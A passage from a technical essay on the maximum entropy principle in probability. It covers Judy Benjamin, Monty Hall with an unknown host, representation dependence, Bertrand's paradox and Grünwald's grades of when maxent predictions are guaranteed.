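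The intuitive answer has a difficulty too. If the odds for the headquarters half were 0 to 1, Judy would seem to learn only that she is not there. Three equally likely areas would remain, two of them blue, so conditioning and minimum relative entropy would both give blue a probability of 2/3. A rule that always keeps blue at 1/2 gives a different answer, and making an exception for this case would cause the probability to jump from 1/2 to 2/3 when the odds reach zero. Van Fraassen took this as a decisive objection to the intuitive rule.

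Grove and Halpern defend the intuitive answer by treating the message as a true report of what headquarters believes and having Judy condition on that. She assumes headquarters has some probabilities for the four areas, starts with a uniform distribution over what those probabilities might be, and assumes that headquarters would always report its odds within red and nothing else. Under these assumptions, headquarters' probability for blue is independent of the odds it reports. If Judy also trusts headquarters, her probability for blue stays at 1/2 whatever odds it reports, even odds very close to zero.

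Grove and Halpern admit that the result depends heavily on these assumptions. "Uniform" could mean something else if Judy described the headquarters' probabilities differently, and the story doesn't specify what other messages were possible. Still, they show that someone who conditions can reasonably keep the probability at 1/2.

### Judy's safest bet

The number 0.533 has a clear meaning in the betting game. Suppose a bookmaker pays 4 for 1 on each of the four areas, and Judy has to divide her capital among them. If she stakes the intuitive probabilities, she breaks even in blue territory. In red territory, her expected logarithmic gain is

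¾ ln (4 × 3/8) + ¼ ln (4 × 1/8) = 0.131 nats.

She has learned something useful about red from the message, but nothing about blue. To secure a gain in either territory, she has to move some of her stake from red to blue. With 0.533 on blue, her expected gain is 0.063 nats whichever territory she is in, and no other stakes guarantee as much.

This explains the number but does not answer the objection. In the game, Nature may put Judy in blue territory with any probability from 0 to 1, because the message is the only constraint. Her earlier belief that the territories were equally likely enters the game only through the bookmaker's odds. If she still holds that belief, the intuitive stakes have the higher expected gain, 0.065 nats against 0.063. The extra money on blue is a hedge against not knowing where she is, and she can hedge without thinking that blue has become more likely.

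### Monty Hall with an unknown host

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. Conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" leaves two equally likely doors, so switching seems pointless.

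But the contestant has also learned that the host chose to open door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had no alternative. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and the contestant doesn't know how he decides. Let h be the probability that he then opens door 3. The probability that the car is behind door 1, given that he opened door 3, is

(h/3) / (h/3 + 1/3) = h/(1 + h).

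This probability is 1/3 for a host who tosses a coin, and it can be anything from 0 to 1/2. It equals 1/2 only if h = 1. A host with h = 1 opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so the probability for door 1 is 0 whenever door 2 is opened. The simple answer of 1/2 therefore can't be right for both doors, whatever the value of h.

A contestant who always switches wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which has probability 2/3 whatever h is. No strategy guarantees more, because none does better against the host who tosses a coin. Under logarithmic loss, the safest forecast gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3. Its expected loss for every host is ⅓ ln 3 + ⅔ ln 1.5, or 0.637 nats, while a forecaster who announces 1/2 always loses 0.693 nats.

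Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust probability updating*, give a version with a fair die. Someone sees the result and reports that it is in either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. After the first report, simple conditioning gives each of the four faces a probability of 1/4. But if the reporter tosses a coin to choose the report whenever a three or a four comes up, then in 6,000 throws we can expect about 3,000 reports of {1, 2, 3, 4}. About 500 of those throws will be threes, so the probability of a three after that report is 1/6. If we don't know the reporter's rule, the safest forecast is also 1/6 each for three and four, and 1/3 each for one and two.

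### When the safe update agrees with conditioning

Simple conditioning on a message is correct if all outcomes compatible with the message were equally likely to lead to it, a condition statisticians call *coarsening at random*. In a drug trial, for example, some patients drop out before researchers can measure the drug's effect on them. The researchers can ignore the dropouts if the chance of dropping out does not depend on the effect, but they often don't know whether it does.

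In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two possible messages overlap. "Even" and "odd" do not overlap, so the condition held in the earlier die example. The host's possible messages, "door 1 or 2" and "door 1 or 3", both include door 1, so he can choose which one to send when the prize is there.

For overlapping messages and logarithmic loss, van Ommen and colleagues found that the safest update follows a mirror image of this condition, *reverse coarsening at random*. Each outcome must have the same probability after every message that allows it. Door 1 gets 1/3 whichever door the host opens, and a three gets 1/6 after either report. The forecaster's loss then depends only on the outcome and not on the message. Since the forecaster knows how likely each outcome was to begin with, the expected loss is the same for every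 host, and the update is an equalizer. (Balsubramani (2026), in *The concentration game*, describes a repeated game in which Bayesian updating is itself an equalizer.)

The same reasoning shows why the odds don't matter to a contestant who bets repeatedly and reinvests. The average logarithm of the odds depends only on how often each outcome occurs. Those frequencies are known here, but they weren't for the die, where only the expected score was known. Van Ommen and colleagues also proved that for some sets of messages, including those that extend Monty Hall, a wide range of losses leads to the same update. They suggest that a cautious person could then treat that update as a belief and not just as a strategy. For other sets of messages, logarithmic and quadratic loss can lead to different updates, even in games very similar to Monty Hall.

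### Before and after the observation

The contestant arrived at 1/3 by considering both doors the host might open. If the contestant instead waits until the host has opened door 3 before looking for the worst case, the probability for door 1 could still be anything from 0 to 1/2, and under logarithmic loss the safest forecast for that range is 1/2. The same happens if the host opens door 2. So the contestant knows in advance that, whichever door the host opens, they will abandon the planned forecast of 1/3 for door 1 and switch to 1/2.

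This happens because the worst-case host depends on which door is opened. If door 3 is opened, the worst host is one who always prefers door 3. If door 2 is opened, it is one who always prefers door 2, and no host can be both. Under zero-one loss the disagreement is milder, because switching after the door opens still guarantees at least an even chance of winning, although tossing a coin at that point guarantees just as much.

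Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, attribute such reversals to a difference between two games. In one, a bookmaker chooses a distribution before the observation, and in the other, after seeing it. They give an example in which an outcome is known to be 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, and the forecaster sees a signal whose connection with the outcome is unknown. The safest plan in advance is to ignore the signal and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. In the second game, the signal helps the bookmaker more than the forecaster. After any signal, the probability of a 1 could be anything from 0 to 1 (an effect called *dilation*), so the safest choice is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

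The two games lead to the same choices if Nature can choose separately what happens after each observation, meaning that the set of distributions contains every combination of permitted probabilities for the observation with permitted distributions after each result. Monty Hall doesn't meet this condition, because one value of h governs both doors. Grünwald and Halpern also show that ignoring an observation is safe if, for every permitted distribution of the outcome, the set includes a case with that distribution in which the observation is irrelevant to the outcome.

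In one sense, the plan made in advance always agrees with conditioning, because one can find it by conditioning a single worst-case joint distribution over the observation and the outcome. In Monty Hall, this distribution is the one in which the host tosses a coin. Maximizing entropy and then conditioning therefore gives 1/3, while conditioning the distribution for every possible host and then maximizing entropy gives 1/2.

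Economists face the same choice when data don't determine everything they want to know. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which a policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The decision maker believes that the target effect is zero on average. It must therefore average −t when the study effect is −2 and t when the study effect is 2, for some unknown t between 1 and 3.

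Suppose a test identifies the right case 90% of the time. The expected effect is −0.8t after an unfavourable result and 0.8t after a favourable one, so approving the policy whatever the test shows has an expected effect of zero for every t. But suppose the decision maker assumes the worst value of t after each result. That value is 3 after an unfavourable result, for a loss of 2.4, and 1 after a favourable one, for a gain of 0.8. The average is a loss of 0.8, which makes approval look worse than rejection. This calculation uses a different value of t for each result, and together the two values contradict the belief that the average effect is zero.

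The comparison is artificial because it allows only policies that ignore the test. Under either method, a decision maker who could use the test would approve after a favourable result and reject after an unfavourable one. But the example shows that finding the worst case after seeing the data can introduce beliefs that nobody held. Lim proves that this is impossible if and only if the uncertainty in the set of initial beliefs is separate for each group of possibilities that the data cannot distinguish. The example would meet this condition without the belief about the average effect. Lim recommends finding the worst case after seeing the data only when the condition holds, and uses the plan made in advance as the benchmark.

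### The objective Bayesian reply

Objective Bayesians can accept that maxent and conditioning conflict, because they do not treat conditioning as a basic rule. They hold that a person's beliefs should fit the evidence the person has now, so when the evidence changes, the person works out new beliefs from all of it. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Landes and Williamson give only a qualified justification for conditioning, based on cases where it agrees with maximizing entropy.

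In a 2010 book, Williamson used an example from Bacchus and others to argue that maxent should win where the two disagree. Someone is sure that Peterson is Scandinavian, and gives probability 0.2 to his being a Swede and 0.8 to his being a Norwegian. They also give probability 0.2 to the statement that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, made up of 0.1 for the statement being true and Peterson a Swede, and 0.1 for its being true and Peterson a Norwegian. They then learn that the statement is true. Conditioning gives a probability of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 that Peterson is a Swede. Williamson considers this quite wrong and the maxent answer, 0.8, quite right.

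Readers on an online forum thought he had it backwards. One argued that 0.8 would be right only if Peterson were a randomly chosen Scandinavian, in which case the initial probabilities would be bizarre. Those probabilities would make sense only if the person knew something else about Peterson, and the maxent answer discards that knowledge. Williamson replied that 0.8 is a reasonable default even without random sampling. He objected to subjective Bayesianism because it permits almost any conditional probability, including one that leads to 0.5.

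Both sides have a point, but the example is weak evidence against conditioning. If the person had a good reason for the initial probabilities, that reason is still evidence after they learn the percentage. If they had none, they made the mistake before conditioning, and someone who started with a conditional probability of 0.8 would have reached Williamson's answer by conditioning. Entropy also has little to do with the disagreement, because once the evidence fixes the probability that Peterson is a Swede at 0.8, there is nothing left to choose by maximizing entropy.

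An objective Bayesian could answer the Judy Benjamin problem in a similar way. If being dropped near the centre of the map is evidence that blue has a probability of 1/2, that probability is a second constraint, and maxent then gives the intuitive answer of 1/2 for blue, with 3/8 and 1/8 for the halves of red. Otherwise, her initial 1/2 was only a default, and she has no special reason to preserve it. This is a fair reply about what she should believe after the message, but she still loses three cents on the ticket if she treats her default probabilities as fair prices.

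## How the list of possible outcomes changes the answer

Judy's default probabilities also depended on her map. Before the message, maxent gave blue territory a probability of 1/2 because the map divided each territory into two areas. If the map had divided red territory into three areas, maxent would have given blue 2/5, even though the ground was the same. This is *representation dependence*, a change in maxent's answer when someone describes the same situation with a different list of outcomes.

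Grünwald gives a simple example with three possible outcomes, 1, 2 and 3, and no constraint. Mr. X lists all three, so maxent gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3. Mrs. Y cannot tell 2 from 3, so her list has only two entries, "1" and "2 or 3", and maxent gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2. Neither knows anything about outcome 1 that the other doesn't, yet no single distribution agrees with both answers.

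The list of outcomes still affects the answer when there is a constraint. Suppose the die with an expected score of 4.5 lands in a square tray that lines it up with the sides. The spots of a two or a three can lie along either diagonal, and those of a six can form two rows or two columns. A one, a four or a five looks the same after a quarter turn. Someone who records the pattern of spots then has nine possible outcomes instead of six. With equal weights on all nine, the maxent probability of a six rises from 0.347 to 0.426, and that of a five falls from 0.240 to 0.153.

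Vocabulary can have the same effect, as Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate. If we know nothing about an object and our only word for its appearance is "colourful", maxent gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If we have the words "red", "blue" and "green" instead, and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours, there are eight combinations. Seven of them are colourful, so the probability is 7/8. (If an object can have at most one colour, it is 3/4.)

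In another of their examples, we learn that half of all birds fly. If we describe things using only the words "bird" and "fly", maxent gives a probability of 1/2 that a thing is a bird. If we use "bird" and "flying bird" instead, there are three cases (flying birds, other birds and things that are not birds), and the probability becomes 2/3.

### Random chords and continuous quantities

Without constraints, maxent with equal weights is the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives we have no reason to distinguish. In 1888 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that this principle fails when there are infinitely many alternatives. His best-known example is the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle.

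- If one end of the chord is at a corner of the triangle and all directions are equally likely, the probability is 1/3.
- If all distances between the chord and the centre are equally likely, it is 1/2, because the longer chords are those within half a radius of the centre.
- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, it is 1/4, because the midpoints of the longer chords fill a quarter of the area.

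Grünwald uses "Bertrand's paradox" as a name for representation dependence in general. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel explains why infinite cases are especially awkward. There are infinitely many chords, so we cannot give each one an equal share of the probability. We can only give equal probability to sets of chords of equal size, which requires a way to measure those sets, and chords have no natural measure. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes indifference to require only that rotating the circle should not change the probabilities, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is then possible.

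The same problem arises with a single unknown number. Suppose we know only that a component's lifetime is between 1 and 100 hours. A flat prior on the lifetime gives a probability of 9/99, or about 0.09, that it is below 10 hours. A flat prior on the logarithm of the lifetime gives 1/2, because 10 is halfway between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale. *Ignorance pdfs*, a set of physics course notes, derives the second prior from the requirement that a change of scale should make no difference. But the requirement doesn't determine the range, which also affects the answer. If the lifetime could be anything from 1 to 10,000 hours, a flat prior on the logarithm would give a probability of 1/4 that it is below 10 hours.

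### Carrying the weights over

In all these examples, each new description came with a new set of equal weights. Suppose Mrs. Y instead gives "2 or 3" a weight of 2 and "1" a weight of 1. Without constraints, maxent probabilities are proportional to the weights, as they were for "six" and "not six". Outcome 1 therefore gets probability 1/3, and she agrees with Mr. X.

Grünwald states the general theorem, a simple extension of a known result. Maxent gives the same probabilities under the old and new descriptions, for everything that both can express, if the new description meets two conditions. It must be detailed enough to express the constraints, and its weights must be consistent with the old ones, meaning that both sets come from adding up the weights on a single list at least as detailed as either description.

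This follows from the exponential form of the maxent distribution, in which the probability of an outcome is its weight times a factor that depends only on the constrained quantities. If two outcomes have the same values of those quantities, merging them adds their weights and therefore their probabilities. For the die in the tray, giving each of the two patterns for a two, a three or a six a weight of 1/2 brings the probability of a six back to 0.347.

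Representation dependence therefore comes entirely from the choice of reference measure. A weight of 2 has the same effect as two hidden outcomes of weight 1, so choosing the weights and choosing the list are the same decision. But the theorem doesn't determine which choice is right. Mr. X could equally well agree with Mrs. Y by assigning his outcomes weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

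For continuous quantities, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral, and p(x) is a density. Changing from x to ln x multiplies the density at each point by x. This changes the entropy by an amount that depends on the distribution, so a different distribution may come out on top. With a reference density m, the formula becomes

∫ p(x) ln (m(x)/p(x)) dx.

The change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Converting a flat m for the lifetime to the logarithm still gives 0.09, while starting with m proportional to 1/x gives 1/2 with either variable.

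### Tickets and odds

In the betting game, the list of outcomes determines which tickets are on sale, and the weights determine how much each ticket pays. Suppose Mr. X's casino pays 3 for 1 on each of his three outcomes. Mrs. Y can buy only two kinds of ticket, one on "1" and one on "2 or 3". To offer her the same bets, the casino must pay 3 for 1 on "1" and 1.5 for 1 on "2 or 3", because betting one euro on each of 2 and 3 costs two euros and returns three if either comes up.

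Equal weights on her two entries would instead mean that both tickets pay 2 for 1. Changing the description would then also change the odds, and therefore the safest stakes. At the original odds, staking 1/3 on "1" and 2/3 on "2 or 3" always returns exactly the starting capital, while staking half on each loses a quarter of the capital if 2 or 3 comes up. When both tickets pay 2 for 1, staking half on each is safest, and the 1/3 and 2/3 stakes lose a third of the capital if 1 comes up.

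Grünwald notes that some people see nothing wrong with the different answers, because Mr. X and Mrs. Y are in different experimental situations. He thinks this leaves open what counts as an experimental situation. The game partly answers that question, since two descriptions present the same situation if they offer essentially the same bets at matching odds. This is enough for someone in a casino, who can read the odds off the board. But if Mrs. Y only wants to know what to believe about outcome 1, she has no odds to read, and the game gives her no reason to prefer either 1/3 or 1/2.

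### Can symmetry supply the list?

We often have a good reason to prefer one list. The die in the tray can come to rest in 24 positions, with any of six faces on top and any of four quarter turns. Rotating a perfect cube can take it from any of these positions to any other. If we give all 24 equal weight, each face gets 1/6, and each of the two patterns for a six gets 1/12. Grünwald relies on natural lists like this one, and so concedes that maxent needs information from outside the constraints. Here that information is the symmetry of the die, and someone who has never seen the object that produces outcomes 1, 2 and 3 has nothing like it to use.

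Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tried to assume less. He agreed that being indifferent between events is dangerous, because intuition about which events are equally likely is unreliable. But he thought we could safely be indifferent between problems. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so if his question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on them.

Jaynes pictured someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. He found that if the circle's size makes no difference, the density of chord midpoints at a distance r from the centre must be proportional to r^(q − 2), for some positive number q. This rules out Bertrand's method with equally likely directions. The probability of a longer chord is then (1/2)^q, which is 1/2 if q = 1 and 1/4 if q = 2. To settle q, he considered a second circle, slightly to one side, that the same straws cross. The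 two circles can have the same distribution of chords only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. He and a colleague then tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the predicted distribution.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that the same symmetries lead to all three of Bertrand's answers. Suppose we throw a dart with a straw that can turn around it, then turn the straw until the dart marks the middle of the chord. If we move the circle slightly, the midpoint now stays where it is and the chord changes. If the circle's position must make no difference, then q = 2 and the answer is 1/4. Or suppose we stand at the centre, spin a needle to choose a point on the circle, walk there and spin again to choose the chord's direction. The size and position of the circle do not affect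 these angles, and it makes no difference which way we were facing before each spin, so all angles are equally likely and the answer is 1/3.

Drory seems right that Jaynes's choice to toss straws determined the answer before he applied any symmetries. Jaynes had a good argument that ordinary tosses would produce his distribution. Any other distribution would differ between neighbouring circles, and someone too clumsy to be sure of hitting a circle can hardly control such differences. But this argument depends on how people toss straws, so it doesn't apply to chords chosen with darts.

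*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) also defends a unique solution, provided we state the problem unambiguously and apply indifference where the randomization really takes place. Van Fraassen had objected to an earlier reply of this kind, in a passage that Shackel quotes. He argued that if someone has to tell us which quantity to treat as uniform, we no longer need a principle of indifference, because its purpose was to make an incompletely described problem definite. Shackel concludes that the paradox remains unresolved.

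Jaynes conceded that his method does not always work. In his example, a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

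### Language as evidence

Williamson takes the basic outcomes from the language of the person doing the reasoning. He accepts that conclusions then depend on the language, but doesn't see this as much of a problem. Languages evolve to help people represent the world and reason about it efficiently, so a language contains implicit evidence about the world. Perhaps we have separate words for red, blue and green because the differences between them have mattered.

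This is somewhat persuasive for words that have been in use for centuries, but much less so for a list that someone draws up for a single problem. Even a useful distinction needn't tell us how common things are. English has many words for precious stones, though the stones are rare. Halpern and Koller raise a further difficulty. Suppose two agents have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, but neither has observed anything yet. Both can describe the distance to a tree. It seems unreasonable for them to reach different conclusions about that distance, or for either to change its conclusion just because it has swapped sensors.

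Williamson also concedes that languages rich enough for ordinary reasoning don't yield a finite list of outcomes, so he has to extend maxent to infinite lists. His results on language invariance help when a person adds an unrelated word, but they don't cover replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", where the new words divide up an old one.

### The price of independence

Maxent's answers depend on how the outcomes are described, but Halpern and Koller show that a rule without this dependence could tell us very little. They call a rule representation independent if its conclusions stay the same under every change of description that adds no information. Suppose such a rule gave "colourful" a definite probability α when we know nothing about the object. We could just as well have started with the word "red", "blue" or "green", so each of these must also get α. If an object can have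 only one colour, "colourful" then gets 3α, and α = 3α only if α is zero. The same reasoning gives "not colourful" probability zero. The two cannot both have probability zero, so the rule cannot give "colourful" a definite probability.

Their theorem covers all information that only rules out possibilities. From such information, a representation-independent rule lets us conclude only that the probability of a statement that is still open is somewhere between 0 and 1. There are exceptions when the information is about probabilities. For example, a rule could turn "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise add nothing, but nobody would want to use it.

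Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent rule can do as maxent does and treat unrelated matters as independent by default. This is a serious loss. If we learn that at least 90% of birds fly, we would like to conclude the same about red birds, since we have no reason to think colour matters. That conclusion doesn't follow by strict logic, because red birds could be among the exceptions.

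They accept that choosing a representation builds in a bias, and that any rule that goes beyond strict logic needs some bias. But they don't think that every change of description should be allowed to alter the answer. Their compromise is to decide which changes are reasonable and require the rule to survive only those. We might agree to replace "colourful" by "red, blue or green", but not "red" by "sparrow". (Grünwald's partial solution restricts the predictions instead.)

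To build such a rule, they start with a set of priors and update each one by minimizing relative entropy. They prove that the conclusions stay the same under a change of description if and only if the priors for the two descriptions match, meaning that every prior in one set has a counterpart in the other that gives the same probabilities to whatever both descriptions can express.

Maxent is the special case with a single, uniform prior. Splitting every outcome into the same number of parts doesn't change its answer, as when Mr. X learns to distinguish two versions of each of his three outcomes. Mrs. Y and Mr. X get different answers because going from her list to his splits "2 or 3" in two and leaves "1" whole.

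With a larger set of priors, our conclusions stay the same under more changes to the list of outcomes, but we can draw fewer of them. For them to stay the same under every change, the set must include every prior that gives each open possibility a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the rule then adds almost nothing to logic. As a compromise, Halpern and Koller suggest using all the priors under which separate subjects, such as colours and birds, are independent. We can then divide colours more finely without affecting our other conclusions, and still infer that an object's colour is independent of whether it is a bird. But the set includes priors with every possible probability for "colourful", so the rule no longer gives a single number for it.

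## Four grades of application, from guaranteed to arbitrary

Where Halpern and Koller enlarge the set of priors, Grünwald keeps maxent's single distribution and restricts the questions one may answer with it.

He compares a function of the outcome to a pair of glasses. A forecaster who knows only that a die's expected score is 4.5 sees the die through its score, but may want to predict something else, such as whether it will show a six or where on the table it will stop. Let φ be the function whose expected value the forecaster knows, and ψ the function to predict. The maxent distribution is the safest strategy in one game, betting on the listed outcomes at odds that match the weights. Whether it also gives a good estimate of ψ depends on the relation between φ and ψ.

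This covers decisions too. The loss from each action depends on the outcome, so each action has its own ψ. A forecaster who treats the maxent distribution as true and picks the action with the lowest expected loss will do reasonably well if the expected losses computed from that distribution are about right.

Grünwald gives naive Bayes models as a familiar example of a distribution that is good for only one purpose. Such a model might sort e-mail into spam and ordinary mail by treating the words in a message as independent within each category. These models often classify very well, but the independence assumption is usually false, so the same model's predictions of one word from another could be very inaccurate.

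### The definition

Let Y be the quantity to predict and Z whatever the forecaster will observe first (possibly nothing). Let 𝓜 be the set of reference measures that the forecaster considers possible. Each measure M in 𝓜 leads to a maxent distribution, and E_M[Y | z] is the expected value of Y under that distribution once Z has turned out to be z. E_P[Y | z] is the same quantity under a distribution P in the constraint set C, any of which could be the true one. Grünwald then distinguishes four grades:

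- *Conditionally correct*: E_M[Y | z] = E_P[Y | z] for every M in 𝓜, every z and every P in C. The guess is right whatever the true distribution is.
- *Conditionally calibrated*: there is a coarser observation V, whose value v follows from z, such that E_M[Y | z] = E_M[Y | v] = E_P[Y | v] for every M, z and P. The guess may be wrong for a particular z, but it is right on average over all the z that share the same v.
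- *Well-defined*: for each z, E_M[Y | z] is the same for every M in 𝓜. The guess does not depend on which of these measures the forecaster picks, but it may be wrong.
- *Ill-defined*: everything else. The guess depends on an arbitrary choice of measure.

A correct application is also calibrated, and a calibrated one is also well-defined. Grünwald calls the calibrated grade perhaps the most interesting, but the 2000 paper leaves it largely unexplained and promises the details in a journal version. (A general account of calibration came much later, from Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*.)

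An example shows what the calibrated grade involves. Suppose a die lands on the left or right half of a table, and we give equal weights to all twelve combinations of score and side. If the expected score is 4.5, maxent also predicts an average of 4.5 on each side. But the true die might land on each side half the time, always show a six on the left, and average 3 on the right. The guess of 4.5 would then be right over all throws together, though too low on the left and too high on the right.

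The grade of a guess depends on both the question and 𝓜. If 𝓜 contains only one measure, every guess is at least well-defined, because no other measure in 𝓜 could give a different guess. But this is reassuring only if there was a good reason to choose that measure.

### When a guess is guaranteed

Suppose first that there is nothing to observe before predicting. The test for a correct guess is whether ψ is an *affine function* of the constrained functions, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of them:

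ψ(x) = α₀ + α₁φ₁(x) + … + αₖφₖ(x).

This has to hold only for possible outcomes, those to which some distribution in C gives a positive probability. If it does hold, averaging both sides gives

E_P[ψ] = α₀ + α₁t₁ + … + αₖtₖ

for every P in C. The maxent distribution is in C, so its guess is right.

Grünwald states without proof that the guarantee fails in all other cases. One way to prove it is to look for a second distribution in C that gives ψ a different expected value. Start with a distribution P₀ in C that gives every possible outcome a positive probability, which we can always obtain by mixing members of C. Then find the affine function of the φ's that comes closest to ψ on the possible outcomes by least squares, and let v(x) be the error at x. The errors from a least-squares fit satisfy

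Σ v(x) = 0 and Σ v(x)φᵢ(x) = 0 for each i.

For a small enough positive ε, P₀ + εv therefore has no negative probabilities, adds up to 1 and satisfies every constraint, so it belongs to C. But it changes the expected value of ψ by

ε Σ v(x)ψ(x) = ε Σ v(x)²,

which is positive unless the fit is perfect, in which case ψ is affine after all.

For the die, let ψ be 1 if a six comes up and 0 otherwise. No straight line in x fits these values exactly, and the best-fitting line leaves errors in the proportions 4, 1, −2, −5, −8 and 10 for faces 1 to 6. Adding 0.01 times these numbers to the maxent probabilities keeps the expected score at 4.5 but raises the probability of a six from 0.347 to 0.447.

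Affine functions also give the exact range for a quantity that fails the test. The function (x − 1)/5 equals 1 for a six and is at least 0 for every other face, so the probability of a six cannot exceed the function's expected value, which is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The die that shows only ones and sixes reaches this limit. A guess is guaranteed when the upper and lower limits are equal. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, treat the general problem of finding such limits, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti, as a linear programming problem.

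### Predictions that follow an observation

Grünwald extends the affine test to predictions made after an observation by treating "Z = z has probability 1" as one more constraint. This does not fit his own definition. Suppose a die has an expected score of 4.5, and a forecaster learns that a throw was even and wants its expected score. The score is an affine function of itself, so the extended test would count 4.5 as guaranteed. But the average of the even throws is 4 if the die shows only 4 and 5, and 6 if it shows only 1 and 6. The added constraint describes a die that always lands on an even face and has an expected score of 4.5, whereas the forecaster's die may also land on odd faces.

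The ordinary test can still settle such cases. To guarantee that the expected value of Y given Z = z is c, the constraints must fix at zero the expected value of a quantity that equals Y − c when Z = z and 0 otherwise. For example, if we know that a six has probability 0.3 and an even score has probability 0.6, the probability of a six given an even score must be 0.5.

### Knowing one's own loss

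Grünwald admits that maxent seems unnecessary for guaranteed guesses, because anyone who knows the expected score can calculate the expected value of an affine function of it with simple arithmetic. He finds one case that is not entirely trivial, the forecaster's own logarithmic loss.

For the die, this loss is 3.283 − 0.371x, an affine function of the score x. Someone who announces the maxent distribution because they mistake it for the true one is therefore still right to expect an average loss of 1.614 nats.

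They may still be wrong about how well other forecasts would do. They believe the linear forecast has an expected loss of 1.635 nats, slightly more than their own. Its true expected loss could be anything from 1.505 to 1.942 nats, so it might be better than their forecast by up to 0.109 nats or worse by up to 0.328.

They may also be wrong about how much their loss varies. Under the maxent distribution, the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.56 nats per throw. The true figure is 0.19 for the die that shows only 4 and 5, and 0.85 for the die that shows only 1 and 6. A bettor who bets in proportion to the maxent probabilities at 6-for-1 odds therefore knows the long-run growth rate, 0.178 nats a round, but not how much growth will vary from round to round.

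The opposite can happen too, where we know the best action but not its expected loss. If the loss is the squared error of a guess at the score, guessing 4.5 has an expected loss somewhere between 0.25 and 5.25. But the difference between the losses from guessing a and guessing b is

(x − a)² − (x − b)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)x,

which is affine in x. So 4.5 is certainly the best guess. To choose an action, we need only the differences between expected losses, which is less than Grünwald asks for when he wants maxent to get the expected loss of every action about right.

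### When any weights are possible

If we have no reason to prefer any reference measure, 𝓜 contains all of them. Grünwald notes that every guess is then either correct or ill-defined, and the two intermediate grades add nothing.

To see why, take any distribution P in C that gives every possible outcome a positive probability, and use P as the reference measure. Maxent then picks the distribution in C with the smallest relative entropy with respect to P, which is P itself. Every such P is therefore the maxent distribution for some choice of weights.

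For the die with an expected score of 4.5, we can thus choose weights that give a six any maxent probability strictly between 0 and 0.7. Without some restriction on the weights, maxent adds essentially nothing to the constraints. Halpern and Koller reach much the same conclusion by requiring that a rule's conclusions stay the same under every change of description.

### Equal weights on what was observed

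Grünwald proposes a restriction for cases where physics or symmetry does not supply a natural list of outcomes. We give equal weights to the possible values of φ rather than to the outcomes, because the information is about φ. We then use maxent only for quantities that φ *determines*, meaning those we could work out from the value of φ alone.

For the die, φ is the score, and each of its six values gets a weight of 1. A more detailed list of outcomes might also record the pattern of the spots or the side of the table. The weights of all outcomes with the same score must then add up to 1, but we may divide that total among them in any way. As with the die in the tray, the division does not affect the probability of a score, so a six has probability 0.347 on every such list.

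The restriction on what to predict is necessary. If two outcomes have the same score but different values of ψ, moving weight from one to the other changes the guess for ψ. Grünwald therefore calls Bertrand's paradox "resolved", in quotation marks, for the quantities that φ determines. The procedure also works after an observation if φ determines both what we observe and what we predict. For example, the maxent probability of a six given an even score is 0.59 on any list.

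In many problems, however, the procedure avoids the paradox by giving no answer. Mr. X and Mrs. Y, who disagreed about outcome 1, had no constraint. In their case φ is a constant, which determines nothing about the outcome, so neither should name a probability.

Maxent is little more useful in Williamson's example of four outcomes, where the first has probability 0.1. There φ has only two values, "first" and "not first", so it does not distinguish between the other three outcomes. We may not give each of those three a probability of 0.3 unless there is a natural list. The quantities that φ determines are affine functions of φ, as they always are when φ has two values, so we could have worked them out without maxent. When even the restricted set of measures gives conflicting guesses, Grünwald recommends that one "refrain from using MaxEnt altogether".

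### Is the new choice arbitrary too?

This application is not arbitrary in one respect, because two people with the same constraint set will agree even if they write the constraints differently. By the affine test, each person's constrained functions must be affine functions of the other's on the possible outcomes, so both people group those outcomes in the same way and give the groups equal weights. This also answers part of Halpern and Koller's objection about agents with different sensors. Before observing anything, neither agent has a constraint, so neither draws a conclusion about the distance to the tree.

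But the proof that the description makes no difference would also work with unequal weights on the scores, as long as everyone used the same ones. Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, find a similar gap in a more general setting. They study inference methods that give the same answer however a problem is restated, for example by counting the people in a building by floor instead of by room. They prove that such a method needs a reference measure, which has to be uniform only if swapping the names of the parts must also make no difference.

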